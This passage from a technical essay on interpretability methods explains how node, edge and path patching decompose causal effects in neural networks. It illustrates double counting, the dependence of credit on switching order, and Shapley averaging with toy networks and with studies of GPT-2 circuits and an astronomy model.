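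In studies of people, a randomised trial could in principle check the assumptions needed to identify the effect of a node intervention. Identifying the effect of an edge intervention that isn't node consistent requires the same untestable assumptions as identifying natural effects. The effect of a path intervention that isn't edge consistent can't be identified even under those assumptions. The paper mentions logic gates in a digital circuit as a possible exception, and a network with stored activations is another.

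### Counting a route twice

Node patching is the cheapest of the three, and it is tempting to read the scores as shares of the total effect. The toy network shows why this fails. The clean output is 9 and the corrupted output is 0. If we start from the clean run and corrupt one part at a time, we get:

| Corrupted part | Paths switched | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | $m_1$ only; $m_1$ then $m_2$ | 1 | 8 |
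| $m_2$ | $m_2$ only; $m_1$ then $m_2$ | 4 | 5 |
| Direct edge | Direct | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of drops | | | 18 |

The sum is twice the total effect, partly because noising $m_1$ and noising $m_2$ both switch the route that runs through both mediators, so the sum includes that route twice. Without the threshold and the square, this double counting is the only problem. The drops are then 2, 2 and 1, and their sum exceeds the total effect of 4 by 1, which is the effect of the shared route.

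In the original network, we can remove the overlap by assigning the shared route to one mediator, as Daniel and colleagues suggest for coarse decompositions. If we assign it to $m_2$, we corrupt $m_1$ only on its edge to the readout. The drop for $m_1$ falls from 8 to 5, and the sum falls from 18 to 15. The remaining excess of 6 comes from interactions among the parts. If we assign the route to $m_1$ instead, we corrupt only the input $m_2$ receives directly from $x$. The sum stays at 18, because $m_2$ needs both inputs and losing either one switches it off. So double counting explains some of the excess, but how much depends on which mediator we assign the shared route to.

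The same error arises in genetics. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* describes a method that uses inherited genetic variants as natural experiments. In its simulations where one mediator caused another, adding up separately estimated indirect effects counted the later mediator twice. Analysing the mediators together gave an unbiased estimate of their joint effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in GPT-2 small by noising pairs of heads and subtracting their separate effects from their joint effect. They paired the S-inhibition heads with the earlier heads that detect repetition or attend to the previous token. The difference was negative for all 36 pairs, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Each head in a pair had a smaller effect once the other was corrupted, as we would expect if one passes information to the other.

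For large groups of heads, the joint effect can be smaller than the effect of a subset. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while corrupting only the 26 heads in Wang's circuit lowered it by 4.75. No single score can describe the other 118 heads, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted, because they then push the model towards the wrong name.

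### One edge, many paths

Patching edges avoids some of this overlap, but an edge can also belong to several paths. In the toy network with two mediators, each path has an edge of its own, so the problem is easy to miss. It appears when we add a third mediator:

$$m_3 = \max(0,\; x + m_1 + m_2 - 2), \qquad y = (x + m_1 + m_2 + m_3)^2.$$

On the clean input, all four terms are 1 and the output is 16. The edge from $m_1$ to $m_2$ now lies on two paths, because $m_2$ feeds both the readout and $m_3$. Corrupting that edge sets $m_2$ to 0, which also switches off $m_3$, and the output falls to 4. The drop of 12 is the combined effect of both paths, and the edge patch doesn't show how much each path contributes.

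Nested patches can separate them:

1. Run the corrupted input and store $m_1 = 0$.
2. Run the clean input, but give this value of $m_1$ to $m_2$ alone. Store the result, $m_2 = 0$.
3. Run the clean input again, and send the stored value of $m_2$ either to the readout alone or to $m_3$ alone.

| What receives the altered $m_2$ | Paths switched | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout and $m_3$ | Both | 4 | 12 |
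| Readout only | $x \to m_1 \to m_2 \to y$ | 9 | 7 |
| $m_3$ only | $x \to m_1 \to m_2 \to m_3 \to y$ | 9 | 7 |

Each path alone accounts for a drop of 7. The two drops add up to 14 instead of 12 because the readout squares its input, so the paths still interact even though we have separated them.

In a real transformer, a single edge belongs to many paths. If MLPs are separate nodes and we ignore token positions, the direct edge from head 3.0 to head 8.6 lies on $26^3 \times 2 \times 26^3$ paths, or about 618 million. To isolate the paths that continue directly from 8.6 to name mover 9.9, an experimenter has to record 8.6's altered output and send it only to 9.9. Each further step along a chosen path needs another nested patch.

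The term "path patching" refers to different interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, defines it as replacing the activation on a single edge. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use it for a method that can give every path its own input. The two-route patch through MLP 10 in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* falls between these, because it leaves the routes through layer 11's heads clean. Readers therefore have to check which routes could change before interpreting a "path effect".

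### What node patching leaves open

*Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of two systems that node interventions can't distinguish. One computes $x(y+z)$ by adding and then multiplying. The other computes $xy + xz$ by multiplying twice and then adding. An experimenter can set the three inputs and see the final output, but can't see or change anything in between. By the distributive law, the two systems give the same output for every choice of inputs.

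However, $x$ has one outgoing edge in the first system and two in the second. Let $x = 2$ and $y = z = 1$, so that both systems output 4. If we change $x$ to 3 along only one edge, the first system outputs $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$, while the second outputs $3 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 5$ because its other multiplication still uses the old value of $x$.

Unlike this experimenter, interpretability researchers can also patch a network's intermediate results. But patching nodes may still not reveal how the parts are connected. Suppose networks A and B both output $x \times m_1 \times m_2$, and $m_1$ copies $x$ in both. In network A, $m_2$ copies $m_1$, while in network B it copies $x$. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0.

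The two networks give the same output if we patch any combination of nodes with their clean or corrupted values. For example, noising $m_1$ makes the product 0 whether or not $m_2$ changes. In a corrupted run, $x = 0$ keeps the product at 0 even if we restore $m_1$, $m_2$ or both. But corrupting only the edge from $m_1$ to $m_2$ in a clean run lowers A's output from 1 to 0 and doesn't change B's output, because B has no such edge.

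Node patching alone can therefore support claims about which components a behaviour depends on, but not about how they are connected. If noising shows that duplicate token heads and S-inhibition heads both matter, it doesn't follow that one group feeds the other. Claiming that it does requires an edge patch or other evidence, such as a change in the later heads' activations when the earlier heads change. In the example above, noising $m_1$ and then reading $m_2$ would be enough to distinguish A from B.

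Replacing the receiver's value doesn't isolate the edge either, because it overrides every influence on the receiver. Yao and Evans (2022), in *Regression Identifiability and Edge Interventions in Linear Structural Equation Models*, discuss two countries that end a trade agreement, which removes each economy's influence on the other. Setting either economy's later state directly would also remove every other influence on it, including the country's own past. Similarly, patching the whole output of head 8.6 overrides its response to every earlier component, not just to head 3.0.

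Orujlu and colleagues also tested the limits of node interventions in a detailed simulation of the human retina. They built two versions in which light-sensing cells sent nearly the same average signal to the next layer of cells, but the second had 40% of the connections blocked and the rest strengthened to compensate. When they held one light-sensing cell at a fixed voltage, the two versions responded similarly, and the average distance between their response distributions was 0.044. Setting all the active connections to the same test strength increased the distance to 0.131.

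This fits the theory, but the node intervention changed one cell, while the edge intervention changed every active connection between the two layers, so some of the gap may be due to the larger disturbance. The experiment also used only two simulated patches of retina.

### What counts as an edge

The difference between a node patch and an edge patch depends on how we draw the graph. If residual stream states are nodes, each head has a single outgoing edge, and every patch on that edge is node consistent. Head 3.0 has a separate edge to head 8.6 only in the rewritten graph.

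Splitting a head's input into queries, keys and values divides each incoming edge into three. Patching all three with the same activation is equivalent to patching the original edge. Patching only the query edge isn't equivalent to patching any edge in the original graph, because there it would be a change inside the receiving head.

When an edge is split into finer edges, their effects don't necessarily sum to the effect of the original edge. Suppose a head's output is $a \times v$, where $a$ is an attention weight set by the query and $v$ is the value the head copies. An earlier component raises both from 0 to 1. Corrupting either the query edge or the value edge alone lowers the output by 1, and so does corrupting both. The effects of the two finer edges therefore sum to 2, although the single edge in the coarser graph has an effect of 1.

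We can also split edges by token position. In the 14-token example sentence, the edge from head 3.0 to the value input of head 8.6 at the final token becomes 14 edges, one for each position that 8.6 can read. In Wang and colleagues' account, only the edge at the second "John" matters. Patching all positions at once can't test that claim.

#### The severed-MLP experiments

Researchers were separating routes at one token before Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually made the model get the fact wrong. They then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured how far the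 probability of the right answer recovered.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that in practice experimenters restore a window of adjacent layers (ten in one of its examples) instead of a single layer.

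These scores showed that the state mattered, but not which route its influence took. So Meng and colleagues restored the state again while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The restored information could still travel through attention and the residual stream, but it couldn't change what those MLPs wrote. With the MLPs frozen, restoring the state in the lowest layers had little effect. In higher layers, freezing them hardly changed the effect. Freezing attention in the same way didn't produce a similar pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers are essential for recalling facts.

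"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes its experiment with frozen MLPs as a way to measure path-specific effects. But the experiment needs only node interventions, because the restored state has the same value for every component that reads it, and so does each frozen MLP's output. In general, freezing a set of nodes is enough to measure the effect of the routes that go around them. To measure the effect of the routes through the MLPs, we have to subtract the recovery with the MLPs frozen from the recovery without freezing. That difference also includes any interaction between the MLP routes and the others.

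*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J. Restoring attention outputs in the earliest layers at the last subject token had a strong effect, unlike in GPT-2 XL, but freezing attention at that token suggested that it was not an important mediator of factual recall. Freezing the MLPs again made a large difference. The paper suggests that the early attention layers mostly recognise the words of the subject's name as a unit.

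### Edges that matter alone but not together

Edges that were tested one by one may interact when combined into a circuit. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, and distinguish two ways it can arise. If one edge lies downstream of the other, patching the downstream edge can block the change from the upstream edge. If the edges are parallel, neither changes what the other carries, but later computation may still combine them nonlinearly.

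In the toy network with two mediators, corrupting $m_1 \to m_2$ and corrupting $m_2 \to y$ each cause a drop of 5, but corrupting both also causes a drop of 5, so the interaction is −5. Corrupting either of the parallel edges $x \to y$ and $m_1 \to y$ also causes a drop of 5, but corrupting both causes a drop of 8, so the interaction is −2.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) tested a possible circuit both ways in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. The model, AION-1, can predict a galaxy's redshift, which measures how far its light has stretched and helps estimate its distance. Adding images to brightness measurements raised the share of variation explained, $R^2$, from 0.869 to 0.931. Much of this gain depended on Head 3, an attention head in the first of 12 blocks. Setting its output to zero lowered $R^2$ by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next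 most important head in the block.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a few later heads relayed Head 3's effect. An automated screen of all 144 heads flagged five candidates outside the first block. Zeroing each one confirmed that four mattered for the dustiest fifth of galaxies, though far less than Head 3 did. This showed that the four heads had some effect, but not that they relayed anything from Head 3.

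To test the links, the experimenters removed Head 3's output from the queries, keys and values of one later head at a time, while every other head still received it. The most important link accounted for 7.1% of the drop caused by zeroing Head 3, and the next two for 4.7% and 4.0%. Links to control heads accounted for at most 0.16%. Yet removing the signal greatly changed the outputs of the four confirmed heads, with changes 79% to 105% as large as the original outputs. A strong connection between two components can evidently have little effect on the final prediction.

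The joint test zeroed Head 3 while holding all four confirmed heads at their clean outputs. If those heads relayed the whole effect, this would prevent all of the damage, and the mediated fraction would be 1. In the dustiest fifth of galaxies, the fraction was 0.030 (confidence interval −0.006 to 0.064). Freezing four control heads gave −0.041, meaning the damage was slightly worse when those heads couldn't respond. Neither test found a dominant relay through the four confirmed heads. The effect may instead run through MLPs, through many weak links, or directly along the residual stream to the final prediction.

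The sum of the separate link scores isn't comparable with the joint score of 0.030, because the link scores cover all the test galaxies and the joint score covers only the dustiest fifth. The tests also use different background settings, since the rest of the model still receives Head 3's output in the link tests but not in the joint test.

For example, suppose a head outputs $h = 1$, two later heads $a$ and $b$ copy it, and the final output is $h \times (a + b) = 2$. Zeroing $h$ everywhere gives 0, a drop of 2. Cutting only the link to $a$ lowers the output to $1 \times (0 + 1) = 1$, which is half of that drop, and cutting only the link to $b$ accounts for the other half. But if we zero $h$ while holding $a$ and $b$ at their clean values, the output is still $0 \times (1 + 1) = 0$. Holding the two heads fixed prevents none of the drop, so the mediated fraction is 0.

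If we cut both links but leave the direct use of $h$ intact, we get $1 \times 0 = 0$, the full drop. So the two heads together carry all of the effect when the direct route is intact, and none of it when that route is cut.

Splitting a component by token position can produce the opposite pattern, in which the parts seem less important separately than together. AION-1 represents each image as 576 tokens. In the dustiest fifth of galaxies, zeroing Head 3 at all 576 tokens lowered $R^2$ by 0.106. Zeroing it only at the 112 central tokens produced 3.0% of this drop, and zeroing it only at the 464 outer tokens produced 41.9%. The two groups cover the whole image, but their separate effects add up to 0.048, less than half of the joint effect. When the head is zeroed at one group, its output at the other can apparently make up for much of the loss.

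## Mediator order and the choice among decompositions

Separately measured effects do not add up to the total effect because every measurement starts from the same run. In the toy network with two mediators, the total effect is 9, but the separate effects sum to 2 when measured from the corrupted run and 20 when measured from the clean run.

If the experimenter switches the paths one after another and leaves each one switched, a path's effect is the change in the output at its step. These effects add up to the total effect because the sequence starts at the corrupted output and ends at the clean one.

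With a separate copy of the input for each path, the toy network computes

$$y = \big(x_1 + x_2 + \max(0,\; x_3 + x_4 - 1)\big)^2,$$

where the four slots belong to the direct path, the path through $m_1$ only, the path through $m_2$ only, and the path through $m_1$ and then $m_2$. Switching the slots from 0 to 1 in that order takes the output from 0 to 1, 4, 4 and 9. Switching them in reverse takes it from 0 to 0, 1, 4 and 9.

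| Order of switching | Direct | $m_1$ only | $m_2$ only | $m_1$, then $m_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Reversed | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Both rows correctly decompose the effect in the same network, but the path through both mediators carries more than half of the effect in the first row and none in the second. Other orders give other decompositions, but the four numbers are always 0, 1, 3 and 5 in some arrangement. The 0 always falls on whichever path into $m_2$ switches first, because $m_2$ stays off until both of its inputs are on.

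### Counting the decompositions

Four paths can switch in 4! = 24 orders, and each order gives a different decomposition. Daniel and colleagues list all 24 and show that there are no others. Each path's effect has eight versions, so picking one version for each path gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ candidate sums. Only 24 of these equal the total effect regardless of what the network computes.

Each path-specific effect is the difference between two outputs. For the four effects to sum to $Y(x) - Y(x')$ in every possible network, each intermediate output must appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the effects form a chain from the corrupted run to the clean one. Every valid decomposition therefore contains one effect measured with no other path switched, one with one other path switched, one with two and one with three.

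In a particular network, an invalid sum can still equal the total by coincidence. In the toy network, the direct path and the path through $m_1$ only each contribute 3 if the other is already on. The path through $m_2$ only contributes 3 in one of its backgrounds, and the remaining path contributes 0 in another. These add up to the total of 9, but no order of switching on the paths produces all four contributions, because the first two paths would each have to come after the other.

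The numbers grow very quickly with more mediators. Daniel and colleagues show that $n$ mediators give $(2^n)!$ decompositions.

| Mediators | Paths | Versions of each path's effect | Candidate sums | Valid decompositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4,096 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | about $7 \times 10^{16}$ | 40,320 |
| $n$ | $2^n$ | $2^{2^n-1}$ | $2^{2^n(2^n-1)}$ | $(2^n)!$ |

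With one mediator, there are two familiar decompositions, each pairing a pure effect with a total effect. The coarse graph of GPT-2 small has 24 mediators, and the number of possible decompositions has about 114 million digits.

### Causal order and switching order

The word "order" has two meanings here. The causal order specifies which mediators can affect which others. The switching order is the sequence in which the analyst changes the paths, and it need not follow the causal order. The analyst can switch a path through layer 11 before one through layer 0, because each step is a separate patched run.

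A transformer's code fully determines the causal order of its mediators, but in studies of people the order is often uncertain. Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, divide differences in health spending between racial groups in the United States among four mediators. They assume that socioeconomic status comes first, followed by insurance, health behaviours and health status. They note that their data can't verify this order, but when they repeat the analysis with a plausible alternative, the main contributors stay broadly the same.

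Getting the causal order wrong misdescribes the system, because the order determines which paths exist. If $m_2$ fed $m_1$ in the toy network, there would be no path through $m_1$ and then $m_2$ to measure. Switching the paths in a different order changes only how the analyst divides the total effect among them. More data or a closer look at the weights can correct a mistaken causal order, but neither can determine which path to switch first.

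The question being studied can sometimes determine which decomposition to use. Switching a path first gives its sufficient effect (what it does by itself), and switching it last gives its necessary effect (what a clean run would lose without it). Either is a good measure for a single path. But only one path can be switched first and only one last, so no decomposition gives the same kind of effect for every path.

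### Averaging over every order

One way to avoid choosing is to average each path's effect over all the orders. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a group. In the toy network, the averages are

$$\tfrac{8}{3},\quad \tfrac{8}{3},\quad \tfrac{11}{6},\quad \tfrac{11}{6}$$

for the direct path, $m_1$ only, $m_2$ only, and $m_1$ then $m_2$. They sum to 9.

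To see where these numbers come from, write $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the four slots, each 0 or 1. Multiplying out the square gives

$$y = a + b + cd + 2ab + 2acd + 2bcd.$$

Each term contributes only when all of its paths are on, so in a given order the whole term goes to whichever of those paths is switched on last. Each of a term's paths is last equally often, so averaging over orders splits the term evenly among them. The direct path gets all of $a$, half of $2ab$ and a third of $2acd$, which makes $1 + 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{8}{3}$.

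When the effects are averaged over the possible sequences of paths, they sum to the total effect, and no path's credit depends on its place in the sequence. Paths that play interchangeable roles get equal credit, and a path that does not change the output in any background gets none.

But the average doesn't show why a path gets its credit. Suppose two components $p$ and $q$ both copy the input, which changes from 0 to 1. If the output is $\max(p, q)$, either component alone can raise it to 1, so the first to switch gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0. If the output is $p \times q$, it rises only once both have switched, so the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Averaged over the two orders, each component's credit is ½ in both networks. The Shapley values are therefore identical, even though the first network tolerates the loss of either component and the second fails completely if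 either is lost.

The average can also be a number that no patched run produces. The path through only $m_2$ has an effect of 0 in 12 of the 24 orders, 1 in two, 3 in four and 5 in six, for an average of 11/6. The average also weights backgrounds unequally. For two mediators, the all-corrupted and all-clean backgrounds each count six times for a given path, while each of the six mixed backgrounds counts twice.

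Some versions of the average use the graph to restrict the orders. *Shapley Flow* (Jiaxuan Wang, Jenna Wiens and Scott Lundberg, 2021) assigns credit to the edges of a causal graph and averages only over orders that a depth-first search could produce. Such a search follows every continuation of one edge before moving to the next, so paths that begin with the same edge switch consecutively. In the toy network, this rule leaves 12 of the 24 orders. The averages become 8/3, 5/2, 13/6 and 5/3, which again sum to 9. The path through $m_1$ only and the direct path no longer get equal credit, even though the output depends on both in the same way, because the path through $m_1$ shares its first edge with another path and the direct path does not.

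### Grouping paths by the first mediator they reach

Combining paths also reduces the number of choices. Zhou's rule of one input per mediator does this by grouping paths according to the first mediator they reach. With $K$ mediators there are $K+1$ parts, one for the direct path and one for each mediator. Each part switches as a unit, so there are $(K+1)!$ orders instead of $(2^K)!$, or 24 instead of 40,320 for three mediators.

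This grouping avoids recanting witnesses. Daniel and colleagues describe both this grouping and one based on the *last* mediator each path passes through, which gives the same number of parts. But with two mediators, the second grouping separates the path through $M_1$ only from all paths through $M_2$. This makes $M_1$ a recanting witness, so the second grouping is practical only in a network.

Grouping doesn't remove the dependence on switching order. Zhou's main formula switches the direct path first, then the last mediator's part, and works back to the first mediator's. Kundu and colleagues also work back from the last mediator to the first, but they switch the direct path at the end. They point out that their decomposition is only one of several valid ones. In the toy network, the two choices give very different results:

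| Method | Direct | First through $m_1$ | First through $m_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's order | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Kundu's order | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Average over all six orders | 8/3 | 25/6 | 13/6 | 9 |
| Each part alone, from all corrupted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Each part alone, from all clean | 5 | 8 | 5 | 18 |

The average also depends on the grouping. If we group the paths by last mediator instead, the three parts play identical roles in the toy network and each averages 3. The direct path's share rises from 8/3 to 3, although only the division of the other paths has changed.

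The last two rows of the table don't come from a sequence. They use what Ou and colleagues call the reference-zero approach, in which every part is compared with the same baseline. Their appendix works out how this differs from switching in sequence. Let $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 when the direct part, the $M_1$ part and the $M_2$ part are switched, and write the average outcome as

$$\theta + \beta_0 r_0 + \beta_1 r_1 + \beta_2 r_2 + \beta_{01} r_0 r_1 + \beta_{02} r_0 r_2 + \beta_{12} r_1 r_2 + \beta_{012} r_0 r_1 r_2.$$

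The reference-zero effects, $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, leave out all four interaction terms. Switching the direct part first, then $M_2$, then $M_1$ assigns $\beta_0$ to the direct part, $\beta_2 + \beta_{02}$ to $M_2$, and the rest to $M_1$. In the toy network, the interaction terms contribute 7 of the total of 9, and all 7 go to $m_1$ only because it was switched last.

Ou and colleagues use the reference-zero version for their main results because they want to know what would happen if a policy changed one factor, such as insurance, and left the others alone. That is a reasonable question, and answering it doesn't require putting the mediators in order. But as they acknowledge, the resulting effects can't be treated as shares of the total gap, and they report the sequential version separately. Ranking components by patching each one from the same run is also a reference-zero method.

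### Layers, heads and parallel blocks

Grouping a transformer's paths by first mediator puts most of them in the parts for the earliest layers. In the coarse graph of GPT-2 small, where each attention layer and each MLP is one node, this grouping has 25 parts. The part for the first attention layer contains half of the 17 million paths, and the part for the last MLP contains only one. If every head is its own node, 25 out of every 26 paths have their first mediator in layer 0.

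This makes the decomposition a poor guide to later computation. In the indirect object task, S-inhibition head 8.6 works mainly on information from earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The decomposition would credit head 8.6 only with the effect of what it reads directly from the embedding, and would credit the earlier heads with everything it does with their signals. The grouping shows which components first received the difference between the prompts, but reveals little about which later components used it. One remedy is to treat the residual stream at a later layer as the input, so that that layer's heads come first.

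Heads in the same layer need no causal order, and no path passes through two of them. A single layer of 12 heads therefore has 13 paths, whereas 12 sequential mediators would have 4,096. Zhou's framework also allows a mediator to consist of several variables whose effects on each other are unspecified, so a layer of heads can be treated as one mediator.

The switching order still matters for these heads. They are causally independent, so neither transmits the other's effect, but their outputs can still interact later. Suppose two heads in a layer each change their output from 0 to 1, and a later component squares the sum. The first head to switch is assigned an effect of 1 and the second an effect of 3, even though the heads are exact copies. An even split of 2 each is hard to object to here because the heads are identical, but real heads are rarely so similar.

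Models such as Pythia compute a layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so no path can pass through a head and then the MLP in the same layer. With 12 heads, a path has 14 options per layer (one of the heads, the MLP, or neither) instead of the 26 in a sequential layer. Twelve such layers have about $5.7 \times 10^{13}$ paths, roughly 1,700 times fewer than GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that the MLP joins the routes that bypass a head in these models, and that their results hold unchanged. The heads and the MLP can still interact, just as two heads can, because they write to the same stream and later layers read it nonlinearly. If an entire layer is treated as one mediator, the list of parts is the same whether its attention and MLP run in parallel or in sequence.

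Ordered layers can also be partly redundant. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced early MLP outputs with averages over prompts whose start year ended in 01. Removing MLP 1 in this way lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. MLP 2's share of the joint effect is therefore 0.517 if it is removed first and 0.733 if it is removed second. An earlier study of this circuit described the early MLPs as a chain in which most of them rely on the ones before. In a pure chain, removing one MLP would make the next one matter less. Removing either MLP 1 or MLP 3 instead makes MLP 2 matter more, so MLP 2 seems to do some of the same work as they do.

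### When the order makes no difference

All these choices give the same answer in a linear network, and also in an affine one, where every component outputs a constant plus a weighted sum of what it reads. The proof uses the tree in which each path has its own copy of the input.

Every component in this tree outputs a constant plus a sum with one term for each path that leads to it. This clearly holds for a component that reads only the input. Now take a later component, and suppose it holds for everything that component reads. The component multiplies those sums by fixed weights and adds them together. Paths that arrive along different edges have different slots, so their terms stay separate and the result has the same form. Continuing to the output gives

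$$Y = c + \sum_p w_p\, x_p,$$

where $w_p$ is the product of the weights along path $p$. Switching path $p$ from $x'$ to $x$ changes the output by $w_p(x - x')$, and no other slot appears in this expression. All $2^{2^n-1}$ versions of the path's effect are therefore equal. Every switching order gives the same decomposition, and so does the average over orders.

Kundu and colleagues give a quick way to add up the paths in the linear case. Let $\eta_k$ be the combined effect on the outcome, along all routes, of raising mediator $k$ by one unit. It equals the mediator's direct weight on the outcome, plus its weight on each later mediator times that mediator's $\eta$. Working back from the last mediator, we need only one such sum per mediator, however many paths there are. In the toy network without its threshold and square, $\eta_2 = 1$ and $\eta_1 = 1 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. The total effect of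 4 is the sum of 1 for the direct path, 2 for the paths that reach $m_1$ first and 1 for the path through $m_2$ only. Attribution graphs, which approximate a network by a linear one, use the same shortcut.

Linearity guarantees that the order makes no difference, but it isn't required. It is enough for the output to be a sum of separate functions, one for each path. A network that outputs $x_1^2 + x_2^3$ is not linear, but neither path's effect depends on the other. Nonlinearity makes the order matter only where it combines the signals from different paths, as the square of a sum does.

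Some artificial transformers come close to this. Tracr compiles human-written code into transformer weights. It stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs from a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction between a component and its bypass was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that ignores switching order could therefore do well on most of this benchmark and still fail on a language model.

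A nonlinear network can also behave almost linearly if the two prompts are very similar. In a smooth network, halving the changes in a component and its bypass cuts their separate effects by about half but their interaction by about three quarters, because the interaction depends on the product of the two changes. So the choice of order should matter least for prompts that barely differ.

### How much the order matters in GPT-2

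Noising and denoising correspond to the two orders in which one component and everything else can be switched from corrupted to clean. Denoising switches the component first, and noising is equivalent to switching it last. If order hardly mattered, the two methods would rank components similarly.

The rank correlation was only 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that it varied widely on other tasks. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word, the correlation was 0.996. It was 0.603 for a test of gender bias and 0.513 for the greater-than task. The lowest value was 0.10, for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. These results fit the prediction about similar prompts, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

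Scores for individual heads in GPT-2 small show the source of the disagreement on the indirect object task. The averages in the last column are the Shapley values for each two-part division.

| Head | Role | Switched first (denoising) | Switched last (noising) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | 0.31 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | 0.60 |
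| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 0.60 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.27 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | −1.43 |

Head 9.6 has the second-highest score of all 144 heads by denoising and the third-lowest by noising. Restoring it in a corrupted run helps the model a great deal, but corrupting it in a clean run also helps slightly. Ranking heads by the average of the two scores would hide the difference between heads 10.0 and 8.6, which have the same average for opposite reasons. Head 10.0 can promote the correct name by itself, while head 8.6 has no effect unless other components also have their clean values.

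These are also averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in Wang's circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean, so one number per head is a rough summary even with the order fixed.

The same problem affects groups of heads. The 118 heads outside the circuit have an effect of 1.44 if we corrupt them before the circuit and −1.08 if we corrupt them after it. Averaging the two orders gives about 0.18, which wrongly makes these heads look unimportant. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, corrupting every head has a smaller effect than corrupting the circuit alone, so the negative effect isn't confined to a few odd prompts.

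#### Backup heads

Backup heads are the best-known cause of such interactions. They contribute little while the name movers are working and more when the name movers are disabled, much like the components in the network that outputs $\max(p, q)$. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only because they removed all three name movers together and then retested the remaining heads. They picked eight heads whose direct effect then passed a threshold, and four of these behaved much like name movers.

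Those four heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether the name movers compensate for them, as in the $\max$ network, by corrupting the name movers and then noising each backup head. For three of the four (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), the effect changed by no more than 0.02, which suggests that compensation by the name movers doesn't explain their low noising ranks. The effects of some other backup heads changed more. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

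A gap between noising and denoising therefore shows that a head interacts with something but doesn't identify what. Identifying it requires corrupting the suspected partners and measuring the head again. The result for the three unresponsive heads means that the term "backup head" covers at least two kinds of behaviour. It doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured only direct effects on the logits and replaced the name movers' outputs with averages instead of activations from a matched prompt.

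The effects of negative name movers, which push the model towards the wrong name, also depend on which other components are corrupted. Corrupting head 10.7 in an otherwise clean run raises the logit difference by 1.25. With S-inhibition head 8.6 already corrupted, the gain is only 0.62. With the three name movers corrupted, head 10.7 is mildly helpful, since corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 0.27. An analyst who corrupts these components in sequence could therefore report head 10.7 as one of the most harmful heads in the model or as mildly helpful, depending on whether it is corrupted before or after the name movers.

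## Handling exponentially many paths

Path patching can measure any single path in GPT-2 small, but no experiment can measure all 95 million billion of them. Researchers therefore either search for a few strong paths or replace the model with a linear approximation that lets them add up every path at once. A search can miss paths that matter only in combination, while a linear approximation leaves out any behaviour it holds fixed, which usually includes how the model computes its attention patterns.

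### Tracing back from the logits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards. They first made the logits the receiver and tested every head as a sender, which led to the name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the receivers and tested the earlier heads, which led to the S-inhibition heads. A third round, with the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers, led to the duplicate token and induction heads. Each round adds one link, so three rounds give a chain such as 3.0 → 8.6 → 9.9.

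*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* traced the greater-than circuit in the same way, starting from MLPs 8 to 11. These MLPs act at the end of the sentence, so other components had to move the start year there. The paper tested MLP 11 first because it is the furthest downstream, and found that it relied mostly on the three MLPs before it. It then tested senders for MLPs 10, 9 and 8 in turn. MLP 9 relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8. All seven heads attend to the start year.

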